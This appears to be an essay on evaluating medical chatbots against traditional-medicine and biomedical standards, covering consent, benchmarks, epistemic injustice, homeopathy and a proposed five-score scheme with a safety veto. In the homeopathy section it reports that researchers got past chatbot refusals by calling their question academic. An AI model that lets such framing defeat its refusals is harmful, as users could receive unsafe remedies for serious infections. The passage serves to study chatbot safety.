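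Supporters of digitisation point out that knowledge also disappears when nobody records it, as when a healer dies without an apprentice. Redvers and colleagues describe how the Batwa of Uganda lost access to their medicines after the government evicted them from their forests in the 1990s, and how some have been arrested for picking their own plants. After the COVID-19 pandemic, young Ogiek became more interested in plant medicine, and recordings could help them learn it. Leaving a tradition out of language models can also do harm, because a model that has learned little about it may draw its answers from another, as DeepSeek did with Tibetan medicine.

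The strongest argument for sharing medical knowledge openly is the discovery of artemisinin, which now cures malaria in patients all over the world. Chinese scientists might never have found the drug if a recipe from the year 341 had stayed within one family. A people that keeps an effective remedy secret may unknowingly be withholding help from strangers.

That argument supports research more than model training. Most of the plants the Chinese scientists tested did not yield such a drug, so any particular secret remedy is unlikely to be the next artemisinin. Having a chatbot repeat the remedy wouldn't show whether it works. A community could instead share a plant with a laboratory under a contract that covers testing, publication and payment, while keeping the remedy out of every training set.

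Another argument for refusal is that it is easier to reverse than consent. A community that refuses can agree later, but once a model has been trained on its knowledge, removing that knowledge from the weights may be impossible. The exception is when the last person who knows a remedy is dying, because refusing to record it is then irreversible too.

Communities can still record their medical knowledge without letting it be used to train models. Terrastories, software described by WHO and ITU, lets communities in the Amazon and elsewhere map their oral histories, including healing practices, and keep most of them behind a community login. At WHO's September meeting, James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International proposed a federated approach, in which each holder keeps its own data instead of handing it to a central database. A community could run a small model with retrieval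 on its own computer, so that apprentices could search their elders' recordings without any model being trained on them. Similarly, Azin and colleagues' Inuit partners asked for help preserving Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect, along with ownership of the material and credit for the elders who coin new words.

An archive of indigenous medical knowledge can't replace living practice. The Batwa, for example, need access to the forest more than they need a database of its plants. An archive also can't settle disputes between young people who want to publish the knowledge and elders who don't. The community has to resolve those by its own rules, without a deadline set by a developer.

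Healers' refusal to share information is harder to defend when it conceals a danger. If they had all information about a kidney-damaging plant removed from a chatbot, it couldn't warn someone who was already taking the plant. The healers have a good claim to control the recipe, the ritual and the right to prepare the medicine, but a much weaker claim to suppress a laboratory finding that the plant is toxic. A developer could agree to leave out everything about how to use the plant but keep the warning.

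## How to evaluate one system against several standards of medical knowledge

When a chatbot describes a toxic medicinal plant, healers can best judge whether the recipe is correct, and toxicologists can best judge whether the warning is adequate. Few developers have consulted both groups, and most rely on a single answer key.

The table compares the main tests by where their answer keys came from and what their scores measured. One of the newest uses real patients' cases instead of exam questions. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 models and 60 practising physicians on 60 outpatient cases chosen from a library of 349 cases from 62 hospitals.

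| System or test | Where the answer key came from | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|
| AyurParam, by Gorugantu and colleagues | Indian examination papers, collected by Devane and colleagues | Knowledge of the modern Ayurveda syllabus |
| TCMQA, by Huang and colleagues | Chinese licensing and practice examinations | Knowledge of the state curriculum |
| Outpatient cases, by Xie and colleagues | Hospital cases, with 60 physicians for comparison | Performance on written cases |
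| DFGLM-TCM | One physician, Hu Kaiwen | Similarity to Hu's prescriptions |
| TreeProbe, by Zhang and colleagues | The *Four Tantras*, through GPT-5.4, Tibetan annotators and physicians | Fidelity to that treatise, and external drift |
| Ugandan malaria model | Published surveys and other documents | Probably agreement with those documents |
| Africa Health Check, by Nimo and colleagues | English-language research papers, through GPT-4o and one researcher | Choice of the listed herb, and preference for herbs or drugs |
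| Depression chatbot, by Zou | None | Nothing |
| Samiksha, by Hamna and colleagues | None; 23 community raters applied four criteria | Whether answers seemed clear, helpful, accurate and complete |
| Myna Bolo on HealthBench | Doctors from many countries | Fit with rubrics that sometimes assumed an American patient |
| IKTRACE, by Azin and colleagues | Expert reviewers, with community validation still to come | Whether the software had found relevant passages |

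None of these studies followed patients who acted on a model's advice, so the scores are not evidence that any system improves health.

The same answer can also be correct under one answer key and wrong under another. Nimo and colleagues described a Cameroonian with malaria and asked for a herb, so a model that chose a drug was wrong. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tests five small models on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, three serious problems in northern Nigeria. Its standard for malaria is Nigeria's national guidance, which requires a malaria test and specifies artemisinin-based combination therapy. Each key suits its own question, but a user who asks what to take for malaria hasn't said which standard to apply.

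### Should the answer change with the language?

Researchers who test medical models in several languages usually translate the questions, keep the original answers and treat any difference between languages as a mistake. This makes sense for many facts, since a dangerous drug interaction is as dangerous in Hindi as in English. Other researchers argue that a good answer may differ between cultures. Bui and colleagues point out that biomedicine itself varies. American doctors estimate the risk of fractures from osteoporosis with a tool with about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty.

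Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals from Germany, Spain and the United States, asking whether an answer should depend only on current scientific knowledge, regardless of the question's language, or should refer to the medical practices of the culture to which that language belongs. They also asked 11 language models, instructing each to answer as a member of one of the surveyed professions working in one of the three countries.

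| Profession | Respondents | People who preferred the same answer in every language | Models imitating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 170 | 53.7% | 83.6% |
| Language technology | 121 | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Anthropology | 57 | 19.2% | 16.2% |

These percentages are averages across the three countries. Among medical respondents, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferred the same answer everywhere. Only the German figure differed from an even split by more than chance would easily explain. At least three quarters of the anthropologists in each country favoured adaptation.

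The models imitated the anthropologists well but greatly overstated support for consistency among the other two professions. They also didn't reproduce the differences between countries. Their answers in German supported consistency less than their answers in English, although German medical respondents supported it most. A developer therefore can't replace consultation with simulated respondents.

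The survey included no patients or traditional practitioners, so it is a weak guide to what users of traditional medicine want. Bui and colleagues think support for adaptation would probably be stronger where traditional medicine plays a larger role, but they have no data on this. Some medical respondents were still students, with graduation years as late as 2030.

The two options also combine several issues. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Buenos Aires or rural Oaxaca, so the language is a poor clue to the patient's culture or health system. Of the 44 respondents who left relevant comments, 13 wanted to keep the medical content the same and adapt only how the model communicates it. Eight objected that language and culture are different, and seven worried that adaptation would introduce harmful bias.

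The dispute is easier to settle if evaluators consider what kind of claim each answer makes. The answer to whether chloroquine reliably cures malaria in Nigeria should be the same in every language. Answers about which clinic is open, what a drug costs or how to raise an embarrassing subject should vary with where the user lives and who they are. A question about what Tibetan medicine teaches on wind disorders should get the same answer in English and Tibetan, because the answer depends on the tradition the user asks about. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking models their questions in Tibetan, Chinese and English, which would show whether the language alone causes external drift.

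### The argument for using only a tradition's own standards

Some people would go further and say that nobody should judge a medical tradition by outside standards at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every answer key depends on some health epistemology, so no key is neutral.
2. Prejudice has given traditional healers less credibility than they deserve.
3. Judging their medicine by outside standards continues this injustice.
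4. Evaluators should not take part in an injustice.

If all four are true, evaluators should use only the tradition's own standards.

The claim that no answer key is neutral is largely right. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's explanation is of little use to a practitioner of Chinese medicine unless it connects symptoms, patterns and treatment in the tradition's terms. They want explanations to be faithful to how the model reached its answer, relevant to clinical work, consistent with the theory and respectful of the culture. But an explanation could meet all these criteria even if the treatment it explains doesn't work.

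The claims about injustice draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) uses that term for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. In Fricker and Law's *Think Interview* (2023), she gives the example of a black woman whose complaints of chronic pain nobody takes seriously. She also describes a pre-emptive form, in which prejudice prevents anyone from asking people what they know. A developer who builds a herbal chatbot without consulting any healers may be guilty of this, although a small budget could also explain the omission.

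Fricker's other main concept, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people can't make an experience understood because their group has had too little influence on society's shared concepts. A Tibetan patient might describe a wind disorder to a doctor who has no such concept and interprets the symptoms only as anxiety. A model that hasn't learned the concept could fail the patient in the same way, which is a strong reason to test fidelity.

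It is harder to establish how much prejudice affects the evaluation of traditional medicine. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen argue in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* that this field lacks empirical evidence. Researchers could measure the effect by showing reviewers identical claims about a plant, attributing them at random to a village healer or a pharmacologist, and comparing the credibility ratings.

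Even if the prejudice is severe, Fricker's account doesn't imply that outside standards continue the injustice. She writes that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, and that an innocent mistake about credibility is not a testimonial injustice. A toxicologist does a healer an injustice by ignoring her because she never went to school, but not by doubting her plant's safety on the evidence that it has destroyed patients' kidneys.

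Too much credibility can also cause trouble. Fricker imagines a family doctor whose patients ask questions that need a specialist. He is their only source of advice, and their trust in him becomes a burden because his best answer may mislead them. A healer whom people consult about cancer, or the developer of a chatbot that speaks in a healer's voice, could be in the same position.

*Decolonising Epistemic Injustice in Global Health* criticises the use of Fricker's concept in public health for encouraging people to give competing claims equal credibility whatever the evidence. This is a good objection to the argument for using only a tradition's standards, but it is weaker against Fricker because her own rule refers to evidence. Her work supports giving healers a fair hearing as evaluators, but not making them the only evaluators.

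### Two-Eyed Seeing

In 2004, Elder Albert Marshall of the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people of Atlantic Canada, put forward the idea of Two-Eyed Seeing. Bartlett, Marshall and Marshall (2012) describe it in *Two-Eyed Seeing and other lessons learned within a co-learning journey* as learning to see with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge from one eye and of Western knowledge from the other, and using both for the benefit of all. Iwama, Marshall and colleagues add in *Two-Eyed Seeing and the Language of Healing in Community-Based Research* that it neither merges the two systems nor pastes pieces of Indigenous knowledge onto Western science. They want records of such work to meet both academic and Indigenous standards.

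Elder Murdena Marshall explains traditional knowledge of a medicinal plant with four concentric circles. The outermost is physical knowledge of the medicine. Moving inward, the others are a personal connection to the medicine, respect for it, and its sacred nature. She holds that science and traditional knowledge can easily share the outermost circle because it is largely empirical, but that nobody can translate the innermost out of Mi'kmaw.

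Her model is useful for testing chatbots. The question of whether a plant lowers a fever belongs to the outer circle, so a laboratory study or a trial can help answer it. A perfect score on questions about ingredients and doses would cover only that circle. No benchmark in English could show that a chatbot had learned the sacred part, and a developer who claimed otherwise would be misrepresenting the tradition.

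Two-Eyed Seeing gives less help when the two kinds of knowledge conflict. Albert Marshall says that which kind has more to offer can change with the circumstances. That is sensible advice for people who work together for years, but a chatbot has to answer immediately when asked about a plant that healers consider medicinal and toxicologists consider poisonous.

### Checking a cure by its outcomes

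Researchers can test a claim that a treatment cures a disease or prevents death, whatever theory lies behind the treatment. Suppose healers say that a tea prevents deaths from malaria. Researchers could give every patient the standard drug, randomly choose half to drink the tea as well, and count the deaths in each group. They wouldn't have to settle whether malaria comes from mosquitoes, bad water or an offended ancestor. If the tea prevented deaths, biomedical doctors would have to accept the result even if they couldn't explain it.

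Iwama and colleagues offer a different kind of proof, which they call "the rigorous laboratory of survival". A people that lived off the land for centuries must have learned a great deal that was true. But its survival isn't evidence for each individual remedy, because a people can survive while using a remedy that does nothing, or one that kills a few patients decades later.

Communities may value different outcomes. A woman with incurable cancer might prefer to die at home after a healing ceremony rather than live two months longer in a distant hospital. A trial that measured only survival would favor the hospital, which would be the wrong conclusion for her. Before a trial starts, researchers should therefore ask the community which outcomes matter, and they should report each one separately so that people can weigh them for themselves.

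This reply changes what researchers measure, but it doesn't exempt a treatment from measurement. A healer who promises to save a child's life has named the outcome to measure. The woman with cancer needs an honest estimate of how long she would live with each option to choose between them. Other claims, such as that a ritual has reconciled a patient with an ancestor, have no outcome that outsiders could check, so evaluators can judge a chatbot's account of them only for fidelity.

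### Homeopathy as a hard case

The difference between following a tradition and helping a patient matters just as much in Europe. The German physician Samuel Hahnemann developed homeopathy more than 200 years ago. Its practitioners choose remedies by the principle that like cures like, and often dilute them until probably none of the original substance remains. Homeopathy has textbooks, training and specialised software, so developers could adapt a model to it as they have to Ayurveda. But a 2015 review by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council found no reliable evidence that homeopathy works for any condition.

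*Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues, 2026) tested four free chatbots on notes from 100 cases of short-term illness, such as coughs, colds and ear infections. The researchers belong to the homeopathy foundation whose teaching clinic treated the patients. On average, a chatbot's suggestions included the practitioner's first remedy in 36.5% of cases, and its top choice was that remedy in 20.8%.

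Doherty and colleagues also report a kappa of about 0.5, which they interpret as moderate agreement between the practitioners and the chatbots. But the figure seems to measure how consistently the four chatbots matched or missed the practitioner's remedy on the same cases, since calculating that from the published counts gives almost the same kappa. By that measure, four chatbots would get a perfect kappa if they all matched the practitioner's remedy in one case and all missed it in every other case.

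The study's larger limitation is that the practitioner's first remedy counted as correct however the patient responded to it. If that remedy failed and the practitioner switched to another, a chatbot that had suggested the second remedy from the start was still marked wrong. Doherty and colleagues acknowledge this. In 24 cases, at least three chatbots agreed on a different remedy from the practitioner's. All 24 patients ended up at least somewhat better, and 16 recovered completely. They might have recovered without the practitioners' remedies, since most coughs and colds go away without treatment, and the study had no untreated group for comparison.

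If a future chatbot matched the practitioner in all 100 cases, its fidelity would be perfect, but the evidence that the remedies work would be as weak as before. Agreement with a practitioner wouldn't show that remedies work in Chinese medicine or Ayurveda either. This doesn't make their remedies as doubtful as homeopathic ones, because each remedy needs its own evidence.

Scoring by agreement can also penalise caution, because a refusal can't match the practitioner's remedy even when seeing a doctor is the best advice. The chatbots refused to suggest a remedy 17 times, including once for a urinary tract infection, which can spread to the kidneys without antibiotics. The researchers got around some refusals by explaining that their question was academic, and ordinary users could do the same.

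### Five separate scores

None of the tests in the first table combines all of these lessons. The following scheme combines them, but it is an untested proposal. It gives each answer five scores, each with its own judges.

| Score | What the judges decide | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether the answer matches what this tradition teaches | Trained practitioners from several schools or, for oral knowledge, healers whom the community recognises |
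| Safety | Whether someone who followed the answer could come to serious harm | A doctor, a toxicologist or pharmacist, and a practitioner who knows how people use the remedy |
| Evidence for efficacy | How strong the evidence is that the recommended treatment improves the outcome in question | Researchers trained to assess trials, with no stake in the treatment |
| Honest attribution | Whether the wording separates "this tradition holds" from "this works" | Two independent readers, and intended users who report what they understood |
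| Community acceptability | Whether the answer is clear, respectful and possible to follow | Intended users, including women and people with little schooling |

Several judges should assess fidelity because no one practitioner knows a whole tradition. Albert Marshall makes this point about Mi'kmaw knowledge and warns that some people are tempted to "just make it up" unless recognised elders check what they say. Practitioners may disagree for good reasons, so evaluators should publish the level of agreement instead of forcing a single answer. If two lineages treat an illness differently, a faithful answer would include both treatments.

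An answer's scores for efficacy and attribution can differ widely. An answer that reported only that healers use an untested herb for fever would get a low score for efficacy and full marks for attribution. Readers may miss careful wording, so evaluators should ask intended users whether, according to the answer, anyone has shown that the treatment works.

An experiment with false evidence shows why fidelity and safety need separate scores. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about the results of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with invented words, unrelated drugs, objects such as a bowling ball, or toxic substances such as mustard gas. Nine models mostly accepted the altered reports and answered with confidence. Even when prompted to be sceptical, they answered "uncertain" on average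 at most 13 percentage points more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. A model with extra medical training did no better.

Each question asked the model to rely on the studies, so the models were partly following instructions. The result still suggests a risk for chatbots that use retrieval. If the library contains a retracted trial or a classical recipe with mercury, a model may repeat it without a warning. Evaluators should add a few such documents to the library and check whether the answers include a warning.

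Evaluators also need to ask each question more than once. Doherty and colleagues repeated 12 queries with the same wording, and the chatbot changed its top remedy for six of them. They also asked one chatbot 75 times why it had not chosen the practitioner's remedy, and it switched to that remedy 44 times. A safety test should include a user who pushes back, for example by insisting that his grandmother stopped taking her tablets and was fine.

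### How an average can hide a dangerous answer

In an invented case, a young man with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, asks about a bitter tea that his tradition uses for the disease. An old treatise contains a rule against taking any other medicine during the ten-day course. In a few small trials, the herb slightly lowered blood sugar.

Answer A explains the preparation correctly and warmly, attributes it to the treatise, and tells him to stop his insulin for ten days. Without insulin, acids can build up in his blood and kill him within days. Answer B tells him to keep taking insulin and warns that the tea might push his blood sugar too low, but the answer is stiff and includes little about the tradition. The judges give each answer five scores out of 10.

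| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer A, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Safety | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence for efficacy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Honest attribution | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Community acceptability | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Average** | **7.0** | **6.8** | **9.0** |
| **Result with a safety veto** | **Fail** | **Pass** | **Pass** |

Answer A, which could kill him, has the highest average score. A safety veto fails any answer with a critical safety failure, whatever its other scores, so the developer has to correct answer A before release. The corrected version still reports the treatise's rule, but explains that the rule dates from long before insulin and that he must never stop his injections.

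Giving safety more weight would put B ahead of A, but a chatbot's overall average could still hide a dangerous answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, and 99 of its answers average 9.0 while the other is answer A. The overall average is 8.98. If safety counted for half of every score and the other 99 answers still averaged 9.0, the overall average would fall only to 8.95. Nobody would suspect from either published number that one answer was potentially lethal.

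*Safety That Does Not Transfer* uses a similar rule. It counts an answer as harmful, whatever raters think, if it recommends chloroquine for malaria or approves of stopping tuberculosis treatment after two months, because Nigerian guidance explicitly forbids both. Its test cases also include danger signs that a model has to escalate.

A veto for traditional medicine would need an equally specific list, written before the test. It could cover failing to refer an emergency, telling someone to stop essential treatment, and recommending a substance known to cause death or permanent injury. If the list included every untested herb, the chatbot could discuss almost none of the remedies people ask about, and users might turn to a chatbot with no safeguards.

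Passing the test wouldn't prove that a chatbot is safe. If a chatbot answers *n* independent questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 dangerous questions without a failure, it might still fail on one such question in a hundred. Developers therefore need to keep checking real conversations after release, with users' permission.

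### Who should hold the veto

Developers shouldn't hold the veto alone, because they lose money when they delay a release. Practitioners and community members can miss rare or delayed harm, such as the cancers caused by aristolochic acid. Some biomedical doctors might block a remedy only because its theory seems absurd to them.

A small panel drawn from all of these groups except the developers would be the best holder of the power to suspend answers. Any member could suspend an answer immediately by naming a specific danger in writing. The panel would then review the evidence, with an outside toxicologist if necessary, and publish its decision. This follows Fricker's rule, since a healer's claim would lose credibility because of evidence, not because of who made it. Practitioners would have the same power as doctors, so they could stop a chatbot from giving a biomedically plausible dose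 of a root that is poisonous unless boiled.

Suspending an answer before reviewing it is right when a mistake could kill someone. But suspending it can also do harm, for instance if the panel blocks a warning about a plant that people already use. The panel should therefore have a deadline, and the chatbot should meanwhile tell users that the remedy is under review and where to get help. Communities should be able to exercise their right to withhold knowledge through a separate procedure, so that nobody has to invent a medical danger to protect a secret.

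Such a panel also needs money and authority. Bartlett and colleagues describe a university programme that taught Mi'kmaw and Western science side by side. Twenty-seven Mi'kmaw students with some involvement in the programme earned science or science-related degrees, but no new students had enrolled since 2007. The three founders blame institutional politics and insufficient funding, and now recommend an advisory council with members from the university and from Aboriginal communities. A panel that a company could ignore or dissolve would be even more fragile, so a regulator or an independent funder should appoint the panel.

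### What an outcome trial would need

Even a system that passed on all five scores might not improve anyone's health. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the adapted chatbot or a comparison. A good comparison would be a general chatbot with the same safety instructions but no special knowledge of the tradition. If researchers compared the adapted chatbot only with no chatbot, they couldn't tell whether the adaptation had helped or whether any careful health advice would have done as well.

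The researchers and the community would need to agree in advance on which outcomes to measure. For feverish children, these could include whether the child was tested for malaria within 24 hours, became severely ill or died, whether the parents felt respected, and how much the treatment cost. Someone who didn't know which chatbot a family had used should record the medical outcomes. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if one group came to more harm.

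The size of the trial depends on the outcome it measures. Suppose 40% of feverish children now get a malaria test within a day, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. They would need about 385 children in each group. Neighbours share phones and advice, so it would be better to assign whole villages to one chatbot or the other. With 20 children per village and a slight correlation (0.05) between children in the same village, each group would need about 750. To detect a fall in deaths from 10 to 8 per 1,000, researchers would need about 35,000 children in each group even if they assigned each child separately. Most trials will therefore have to measure earlier steps, such as prompt testing, that have a well-established link to survival.

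A trial of the chatbot wouldn't show whether the herbs work. If the chatbot persuaded more parents to have their children tested, the children might recover because of drugs from the clinic, and people might credit the herbal tea. Researchers would need a separate trial of the tea, in which healers prepare it in the traditional way and every child receives the standard drug.
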